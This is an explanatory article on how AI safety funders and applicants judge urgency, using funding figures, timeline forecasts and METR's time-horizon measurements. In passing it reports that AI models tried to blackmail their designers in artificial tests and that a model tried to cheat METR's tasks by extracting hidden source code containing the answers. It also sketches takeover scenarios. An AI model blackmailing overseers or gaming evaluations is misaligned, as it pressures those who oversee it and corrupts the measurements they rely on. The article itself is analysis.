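# How AI safety funders and applicants judge urgency and windows of opportunity

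## What a claim of urgency says, and who makes it

AI safety funding is the money that foundations, private donors and governments spend on reducing the risks of advanced AI. It pays for technical research, tests of AI models, policy work and training for people in these fields. Funders turn down many more proposals than they support, and one way to raise a proposal's priority is to argue that it needs the money now because an opportunity is closing or about to open.

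People often mix that argument with two others, that the work matters and that nobody else is paying for it. When the UK government's AI Security Institute launched a grant fund in 2025, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", according to the technology news site DIGIT. Only "urgent" is a claim about when money has to arrive, since "under-resourced" describes how much there is. Irving said the problem was urgent because research was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI development, but he gave no date.

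### The funders and the applicants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the work) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to this work in 2026 and is deliberately speeding up its decisions, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

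Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs some funds of its own. One of these, described in Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, backed 18 organisations in its first nine months and has "urgent opportunities" among its stated purposes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend grants. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has paid for most of the rounds, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual first stop for individuals and very small projects, no longer takes applications. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026) announced that the fund would close and spend its remaining money, about $3.7 million, with roughly a quarter going as a seed grant to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund made more than 820 grants totalling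 just under $35 million over its life, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund, itself a small grantmaking platform, warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | How grants start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own research; some open calls |
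| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Its own research; occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No open application |
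| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Rolling applications |

Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving exceeds the organisation's own $351 million because it includes all of two funds with a wider scope. With the smaller funders included, the bulletin's rows sum to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. Of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, $29 million was Moskovitz's, so the field is also less diverse than it looks.

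Governments are the other source. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before release. An opinion piece, Mint's *AI oversight* (2026), calls it the best-funded agency of its kind. It reports that the institute received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million a year for its American counterpart. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million as part of a package of around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The institute also makes grants through its Alignment Project, the fund that Irving was launching, which pools public, corporate and philanthropic money. The first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with a ceiling of £1 million each, the institute reports. OpenAI contributed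 £5.6 million to the pool, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

Applicants range from a student who wants a few months' living costs to research organisations with budgets in the tens of millions. At the small end, the training organisation BlueDot Impact has made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,000. Academic labs, think tanks and new nonprofits fall in the middle. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered them between $50,000 and $5 million for anything from computing costs to a new institute. At the large end, the research nonprofit FAR.AI raised commitments of over $30 million from several funders in one year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Competition can be stiff, as in 2026, when the platform grantmaking.ai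 received 581 applications for a $1 million round and funded 33.

Many applicants surely plead urgency, but funders do too. The funders that Manifund marks as taking general applications account for only about $140 million of the $1.85 billion in funding expected in 2026. Much of the rest starts with a funder's own staff, who spot an opportunity and then have to persuade colleagues or a donor that it is urgent. Funders also make claims about timing when they ask each other and new donors for money. Readers therefore have reason to allow for self-interest in claims from both applicants and funders.

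### Windows, lead time and the point of no return

A *closing window* is a period after which an action becomes impossible or much less effective. It may concern only one person's career. The launch post for the Transformative AI Fund points out that applicants who cannot get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job, and their planned project may never happen.

An *opening window* is a period, often after a shock, in which an action that was blocked becomes possible. Britain in the autumn of 2026 is a plausible case. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, which put governments under pressure to act, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). Britain then pledged an extra £120 million to guard against those risks. This sequence fits an opening window, but Britain might have pledged the money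 anyway.

A *dated window* has limits set by scheduled events, such as a law taking effect, an election or a budget. The British announcement came on 24 October, four days before the annual budget, and anyone hoping to influence that budget had to make their case well before then.

The three call for different behaviour. With a dated window, a funder can plan backwards from the date. With a closing window, the date is uncertain and the funder has to act on an estimate of it. An opening can arrive without notice and may be brief, so the useful grant is often one that paid for drafting the proposal or hiring the team beforehand.

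All of this depends on *lead time*, the time from a funding decision to the moment the work can have its effect. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy promised a decision within roughly two months of an application and expected single projects to run for six months to two years. An applicant would therefore finish the research some eight to 26 months after applying, and an AI company would still have to read it and use it. For fundamental research, Open Philanthropy conceded that getting from early ideas to usable techniques often takes many years or even decades. Money shortens only some of these stages. Coefficient Giving notes that organisations need "calendar time" to hire and plan, however much funding they receive.

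A little arithmetic shows how lead time and urgency interact. Let *t* be the date of the decision, *L* the lead time and *C* the date on which the window closes. The work arrives in time only if *t* + *L* comes before *C*. Since nobody knows *C*, what a funder has is a probability that it falls later than *t* + *L*, and the cost of waiting is the amount by which that probability drops. Suppose a funder spreads its guess for *C* evenly over the next ten years. A project with a two-year lead time has an 80% chance of being in time if it gets its money today and 70% if it gets it next year, so the delay costs ten percentage points. Now suppose the funder is 90% sure that the window will shut within two years. The same project has at most a 10% chance even if the money goes out this afternoon, and haste can save no more than that. Belief in an early deadline makes quick projects more urgent.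 It can make slow ones hopeless, which is a different thing and calls for a different grant. (The sum treats late work as worthless, which is too harsh for most research.)

For AI risk as a whole, *C* should be the *point of no return*, the date after which people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that planning should use this date rather than the day AI systems take control, which may come years later.

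Kokotajlo gave three examples of situations in which it is already too late, although no AI has taken control. In the first, a developer has a superhuman system still under containment, nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who cannot be convinced of the danger in time are about to build their own. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down, while capabilities outrun safety techniques. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government or company will take the risk seriously. He concluded that spending years on credentials looks like a poor bet if timelines are short. (*Timelines* here means someone's probability distribution over when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about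 as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The same reasoning applies to any grant with a long lead time.

A commenter on the post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, whereas a takeover would be a fact about the world. In the commenter's example, a falling ball passes the last point where a weak net could catch it well before the last point where a strong net could, so the net has to be chosen before asking when it will be too late. The commenter also expected influence to decline gradually and thought much of it might already be gone. Kokotajlo agreed that the point is relative and replied that he had defined it for a particular "we", with the influence those people have now. His post had also allowed for a gradual loss.

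The objection seems right, and it is more useful to funders than the original formulation. A campaign for a law, a research agenda and a training programme can lose their chance to make a difference at different times. An applicant who invokes the point of no return should say which point they mean and which kind of work it applies to.

### Five questions for a timing claim

A complete timing claim answers five questions. The scheme is this reference's own.

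1. What closes or opens?
2. When?
3. By what mechanism?
4. Can the work be ready in time?
5. Why could later money not do the same job?

An answer to the first question must name an action and someone who could take it, so "the future of AI" is not an answer. The second answer, the date, can be a range or a probability. The third, the mechanism, lets a funder check the claim, because a funder can look up a bill's timetable or a job offer's expiry date but has nothing specific to look up for "AI is moving fast". The fourth answer compares the lead time with the date.

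The fifth is the hardest, and probably the one most often missing from claims of urgency. A grant may be able to wait even when a window is closing, if next year's money could fund a substitute. For example, one researcher may take a university post, but another may become available in the spring.

A grant can fail these questions and still be a good one. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains over $1 million of grants by saying that the risks of the most capable AI systems "are no longer hypothetical". That is a respectable reason to fund the work, but it concerns the size of the danger and does not explain what a donor would lose by giving in 2027 instead.

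### A worked example: the "narrow window" of October 2025

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under the name Open Philanthropy, appeals to other donors. It begins with evidence that the danger is growing. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and other models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. Experts and forecasters had estimated in a survey that AI matching top virologists on certain tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028, and within months AI models had some of those abilities. According to the article, these developments "leave a narrow window of opportunity" for philanthropy to make a leveraged difference, for which it gives four reasons.

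Good Ventures declines some excellent grants that other funders could make, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. This opportunity lasts as long as Good Ventures keeps its present scope, which the article says has changed only gradually.

Policy organisations also need a mix of funders. A right-of-centre group benefits from having identifiably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. Many grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget, so each dollar from another donor can allow them to accept about one more from Good Ventures. This is a good argument about who should give, but it would bear on when to give only if, say, a particular group had to broaden its funding before a particular vote, and the article gives no such example.

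The third reason is that so much of the money is in one place that one funder's blind spots become the field's. The organisation admits it was slow in technical safety research while a smaller fund was already active there. This reason does involve time, but the delay is in the past. The remedy, more independent funders, would be as sound in 2028 as in 2025.

The last reason the article gives for urgency is underfunding. Philanthropy spent roughly $9–15 billion on climate risk in 2023, which the article puts at about 20 times what it spent on AI safety and security in 2024. This compares spending on two causes, so it doesn't show whether giving now is better than giving later.

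Open Philanthropy believed it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. This is the organisation's own estimate, given without a calculation in an article recruiting donors for it to advise. Even if the estimate is right, it compares one donor's dollar with another's in the same year. A claim about timing would need to compare the value of a dollar spent this year with that of a dollar spent next year.

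So the article's argument is mostly about neglect. It answers the five questions poorly. It never says what is closing, gives no date for the closing (2028 is part of the epidemic estimate), and doesn't explain why the good grants would be gone for a donor who arrived two years later.

The claim leaves out a mechanism, but perhaps the window is the period before other funders arrive and end the neglect, while the best grants are still unfunded. The donor really would lose leverage as that window closed. But if it closes because someone else has paid for the research, the research still happens, and the late donor loses only the chance to be the one who made the difference. A donor may care a good deal about that, but it is a weak reason for the field to hurry.

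This window did not close quickly either. In July 2026, nine months later, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Total giving was rising steeply, but mostly from the same sources. The need for different funders remained, as one would expect of a standing condition.

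A later passage in the article comes closer to a timing claim by describing an opening. Coefficient Giving saw many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, because new AI capabilities had given safety researchers better tools, more qualified people wanted to do the work, and political appetite for advocacy had grown. That answers the first question and part of the third, but leaves out when the opening might end. Political appetite can fade, which favours moving now, but the tools will presumably keep improving, and to that extent a dollar spent on research later would buy more.

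## From forecasts of AI progress to a planning deadline

When funders and applicants estimate the date a window of opportunity will close, they usually base it on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. But two people who accept the same forecast can still face different deadlines, because their projects may take different amounts of time and help in different circumstances.

### Turning a distribution into a deadline

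To estimate a project's expected value, a planner starts with a probability for each year in which transformative AI might arrive, where *p*(*a*) is the probability that it arrives *a* years from now. The planner then excludes the scenarios in which the work would come too late, and multiplies each remaining probability by *v*(*a*), the value of the finished work in that scenario. A project with lead time *L* has an expected value equal to the sum of *p*(*a*) × *v*(*a*) over every *a* greater than *L*. Strictly, the deadline is the point of no return, which may come before AI arrives.

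In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies a simple version of this calculation to his own work. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, including planning, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for its influence to build. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord used to think there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he overrated that argument.

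The same calculation can rank two projects. Suppose project A will be ready in one year and is worth 1 if the AI has not arrived by then, while project B will be ready in four years and is worth 2 on the same condition. Either is worth nothing if it is late. If the chance of arrival is 3% by year 1 and 20% by year 4, A has an expected value of 0.97 and B has 1.6, so B ranks higher. If the chances are 10% and 60%, the values are 0.9 and 0.8, so A ranks higher.

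Both projects fail if AI arrives during the first year, so those scenarios don't affect the ranking. The ranking depends on the chance that AI still hasn't arrived by year 4, given that it didn't arrive in year 1. B ranks higher whenever that chance is above 50%. The chance is 82% in the first case and 44% in the second.

Even quite short timelines can leave B ahead. In March 2026 Ord reported that Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people who expect powerful AI soon, gave a 10% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive within a year, and a 50% chance within about four years. With those probabilities, B is ahead by 1.0 to 0.9.

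So far the example treats help as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, but help could be worth more in the early scenarios, perhaps because few others are preparing for them. With the 3% and 20% forecast, A overtakes B only if help in the scenarios between years 1 and 4 is worth nearly five times as much as help in the later ones. That is a large multiplier, though some arguments for favouring early scenarios imply one of about that size.

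A planner who wants a single latest start date can subtract a project's lead time from their median forecast. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so a five-year project started after 2033 would more likely than not be late. For someone whose median is 2027, the latest start date was 2022. But the median is a poor cut-off because a project with a 40% chance of being in time may still be the best one available.

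### METR's trend and the date people draw from it

Much of the evidence behind recent forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long human experts need for each of many tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's *time horizon*. The original tasks ranged from steps that take a programmer a second to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

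In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months. That doubling time is equivalent to growth of about ten times a year.

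Going from a week of work to a year of work (about 50 working weeks) takes between five and six doublings. If the trend continues, AI would get there in the summer of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2030 at the older rate of seven months. The choice of doubling time alone therefore moves the date by more than a year and a half.

Nobody knows whether a one-year horizon is the right threshold, either. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". They could not tell which horizon corresponds to AI programmers that valuable, or whether any finite horizon does, and experts disagree strongly about whether the trend in horizons will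 bend upwards.

The measurements are also rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

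In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the benchmark's tasks because a computer can score all of them automatically, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the human comparison group is small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

"Almost nothing" seems too strong for a measure that has tracked several years of obvious improvement, but METR's own later work supports the complaint about tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks whose answers a computer could check. The models did worse on work that needs judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon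 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is therefore better evidence for some deadlines than for others. It is fairly direct evidence of the date if a window closes when AI can write nearly all of a company's code. Estimating when a window will close also requires some other argument if it depends on AI being able to choose research directions without people.

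### How far apart the forecasts are, and how often they move

Kokotajlo's group published its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding and AI research by 2027, the year Kokotajlo had earlier given as his median. Around the turn of the year, the group moved its estimate for automated coding back to the early 2030s and its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Romanian news site HotNews.ro (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*). Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said many people had also lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

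The estimates then reversed direction and moved earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, then raised the figure to about 75% in July as more data came in. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

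METR's findings caused most of that last move. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures and says METR attributed most of the speedup to AI itself. Three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup as large as the one the project now inferred.

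The November forecast warrants caution. The group published it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, and its methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Anthropic had also redacted parts of METR's report, which makes the findings harder for outsiders to check, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because the AI Futures Project's dates draw directly on METR's findings, an applicant who cites both is largely citing the same evidence twice.

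The 2027 forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A grant to bring about a slowdown aims to make that assumption false, so its funder needs a forecast that includes some chance that the grant succeeds.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have moved further over a longer period. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), by 2041, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Ord cites a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years.

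The forecast in the first row below dates from 2026, and the rest come from Ord's essay of that year.

| Forecaster | What would have to arrive | Central date | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers | 2027 | If nobody slows development deliberately |
| Kokotajlo, March | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
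| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | |
| Ord, March | AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over if misaligned | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI that does all remote work | 2045 | |

Some of the 18-year gap comes from the different milestones, and the forecast in the first row also draws on evidence from November. Much real disagreement surely remains. But the ranges matter more for planning than the gaps between the central dates. Ord reads Kokotajlo's March forecast as implying a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. On those figures, a funder who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

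Plans also have to allow for revisions to the forecasts. Within about 20 months, the AI Futures Project moved its expectations from 2027 to the 2030s and then most of the way back. Someone who cancelled slow projects at the first forecast, restarted them at the second and cancelled them again at the third would have finished very little. A grant with a three-year lead time will span several such revisions, so the case for it has to hold across the range of forecast dates.

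### Why early scenarios might deserve extra weight

A funder might reasonably give early arrival more attention than its probability suggests. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), when most people thought early arrival unlikely. He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years off. We can foresee the near future better, so we have a better idea of what would help if AI arrives soon. People will also have had less time to work on its risks in that case, so one more person's work adds more.

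Cotton-Barratt considered a problem of unknown difficulty, which might take ten researchers or ten thousand to solve. The chance of solving such a problem grows roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Doubling the number of researchers from 10 to 20 then helps about as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one extra researcher is roughly inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem.

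His first model multiplies three ratios. For each he used the median guess of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work aimed at early arrival was 1.5 times as well targeted.
- The late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work.

The product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as one on late arrival.

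The second model allows for growth. Work done today attracts more people, so a 1% increase in effort now means 1% more effort at every later date. Under the logarithmic assumption, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The comparison then depends only on how likely each scenario is and how much work it has already received. Prior work matters because the same amount of new work is a larger percentage of a smaller total. Colleagues guessed that the late problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes late-arrival work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-arrival work.

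The two models disagree because Cotton-Barratt built them to err in opposite directions, and he expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs are also uncertain, since three of the four ratios rest on five guesses each. The first model gives about 0.12 with all the lowest guesses and 153 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work were of similar value, with a weak case for doing more on early arrival.

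Ord's "soon" period ends in 2035, and several of the forecasts above now put the chance of arrival before then at better than even. If early and late arrival are equally likely and nothing else has changed, his two models give 15 and 3, both favouring work on early arrival. But other things have changed. Ord believes that people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly towards early arrival and may even be betting on it, though he admits that it is hard to see how all the work is distributed. If more past work has gone into early scenarios than late ones, the second model's advantage for early work shrinks or reverses. The first model is less sensitive to this, because a late arrival still leaves more years in which to attract effort.

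### Work that is urgent even if AI is far off

Cotton-Barratt was building on Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about the timing of labour. Ord's main reason for doing work later was what he called *nearsightedness*. A person who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done nearer the time.

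Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Changing direction sooner saves more effort, and skills or better organisation gained early are useful for longer. Recruiting can compound, since new people recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early could well yield a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended a decade of strategy, training and growth, with more research on specific risks in the following decades.

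Ord based that advice on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. His decade of preparation ended in 2024. So even on his original schedule, the balance should now be shifting towards specific research, and people who expect human-level AI sooner have reason to shift it further.

Ord's last consideration, about which he was least certain, was *serial depth*. Some work has to be done in order, however many people are available, just as the storeys of a skyscraper have to be built one after another. This can make work urgent even if timelines are long. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, took this argument furthest in a discussion under his post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He argued that the safest approaches to alignment seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems,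 which might take a century even if people start now, so waiting for a clear ten-year warning would leave far too little time.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not on time. He argued that money saved today will grow and people will know more later, so a funder who expects a warning has reason to wait. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, his post on Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to the right places. The firm would notice quickly and replace the AI. Hanson also distrusted calls for more money from people whose field would receive it.

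The disagreement is about whether more money later can make up for lost time. One commenter on Dai's post guessed that a software team's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, finishing a job in five years instead of ten would take a hundred people instead of ten. Another objected that if the problem needs a single breakthrough, the chance of success would rise with the number of separate teams trying for it. Both can be right about different problems, since late money works tolerably well when many teams can search in parallel and badly when the work is a long series of ideas that each depend on the last. Dai added that a future funder may be no better than a present one at turning money into qualified researchers.

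Hanson's case also depends on a warning that is clear and leaves time to respond, and a taxi firm's failure is unusually easy to see. Yet Dai's argument supports steady funding better than a rush. If arrival is equally likely in each year of a century, starting a long project one year later lowers its chance of finishing in time by only one percentage point.

### Does acting on short timelines follow from believing in them?

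In a post, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving attributes their shift towards shorter timelines largely to rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and daily use of AI. These are reasonable grounds, but they are not independent evidence, because a better coding agent would show up in all four. The post also acknowledges uncertainty about the projections and says that most of the organisation's work is worth doing even under long timelines. That strengthens its case for the grants, and means that short timelines cannot be the whole reason for making most of them.

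Coefficient Giving has a separate team for short-timelines planning, launched in 2025 under Claire Zabel. According to her staff profile, *Claire Zabel*, the team finds and carries out new initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon. The other AI teams divide the work by theme and hedge across different arrival dates. One group can therefore look for projects that make sense only on a short timeline, without every grantmaker having to share the forecast.

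Believing in short timelines doesn't by itself settle the choice between the two projects in the example. Someone who gives a 50% chance that AI arrives within one year and 70% within four has very short timelines, yet B still beats A by 0.6 to 0.5. Half the probability falls in the first year, when neither project is ready, and in most of the remaining scenarios AI arrives late enough for B. This person needs a third project that is ready in three months, if a good one exists. Short timelines are a strong reason to look for such projects, but a weaker reason to choose a one-year project over a four-year one.

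A funder can act on short timelines without thinking they are likely. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought early arrival was much less likely than later arrival, but under his first model, it was still better to work on the early scenario.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, but he has since met many people who credit it with bringing them into the field. One success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence for slow projects in general, but it illustrates what a funder can lose by treating an early deadline as certain.

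Ord points out that if transformative AI comes as late as 2035, the leading companies, the US government and the technology may have changed, so grants tailored to today's officials or models would lose value. People who had loudly predicted an earlier date might also have lost their credibility. Cotton-Barratt had the same worry in 2015, and thought people could guard against it.

How much weight a funder should give to early scenarios depends partly on its size. If Coefficient Giving planned for only one arrival date, most of the field's money would depend on that date being right, so it has good reason to divide its budget among several. A donor with $1 million can leave hedging to the field as a whole and fund whichever scenario the larger funders have neglected, which in some years will be the late one.

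## Adoption figures as evidence that time is short

Some arguments for urgency are based on how fast people are adopting existing AI, rather than on a forecast of transformative AI. A technology is easiest to change before people depend on it, so the faster it spreads, the less time there is to build in safeguards.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of technology David Collingridge. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the passage that later writers cite most. It describes the *Collingridge dilemma*: while people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

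Applicants who cite adoption figures rely on the second half of the dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to change as more people use it. The first half, that its effects are hard to foresee early on, is a reason for caution. Money spent early may buy safeguards against the wrong harms, as Ord warned with his idea of nearsightedness. But adoption also makes it clearer what needs changing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. For example, nobody could have learned much about how companion chatbots affect teenagers before teenagers used them.

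Collingridge's advice was more specific than "act early". Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, including keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing *entrenchment*, the process by which other systems and habits grow up around a technology until it is hard to remove. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones, because relying on the large ones leaves a society fewer ways to change course. This suggests funding work that makes later changes easier, such as making it simple for a hospital to switch from one AI supplier to another. Such work is useful even if nobody yet knows which harms will appear.

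### What funders conclude from adoption

In June 2026 a group of funders offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The funders were Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, they observe that people are increasingly deploying agents where they interact with one another, and infer that making each model safe on its own is not enough. They call the research "urgently needed" in the foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, and expect market forces to deal with some of the problems but not all.

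The funders also concede that in most present cases one actor runs all the agents, and that mixed populations of agents with different owners are only starting to appear. This helps their case, because the arrangement they worry about is still rare enough to shape easily. But it also means their argument depends more on a forecast of adoption than on adoption so far.

The US National Institutes of Health drew a milder conclusion from a similar premise. In *Research on Chatbots and their Usage*, posted in September 2026, NIH says that chatbots are becoming part of daily life, including in health advice and informal caregiving. It invites researchers to propose studies through its ordinary application routes, and the notice runs until April 2028. NIH evidently thinks the subject matters, but it set up no special call and kept to its normal timetable.

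Two documents from 2025 concern AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. *Call for proposals for a technology assessment study*, from DIZH, the digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, cites growing use, especially by young people, as a reason to study the opportunities and risks. Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* goes further, describing companion use as "surging in popularity" and saying that systems designed to imitate human interaction raise "urgent questions" about emotional safety and dependency.

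The popularity of AI companions shows that many people are exposed to a possible harm, but not that an answer in 2028 would come too late to help them. There is still a reasonable argument for speed, because if companions do harm some users, every year of delay means another year of harm, even if no window of opportunity ever closes. The same argument applies to malaria nets, and a funder should compare the harm from delay with the harm that other grants could prevent in the same year.

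### Reading the Census series

The main official figures on AI use by American firms come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the bureau asks about 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 20,000 replied each time in late 2025.

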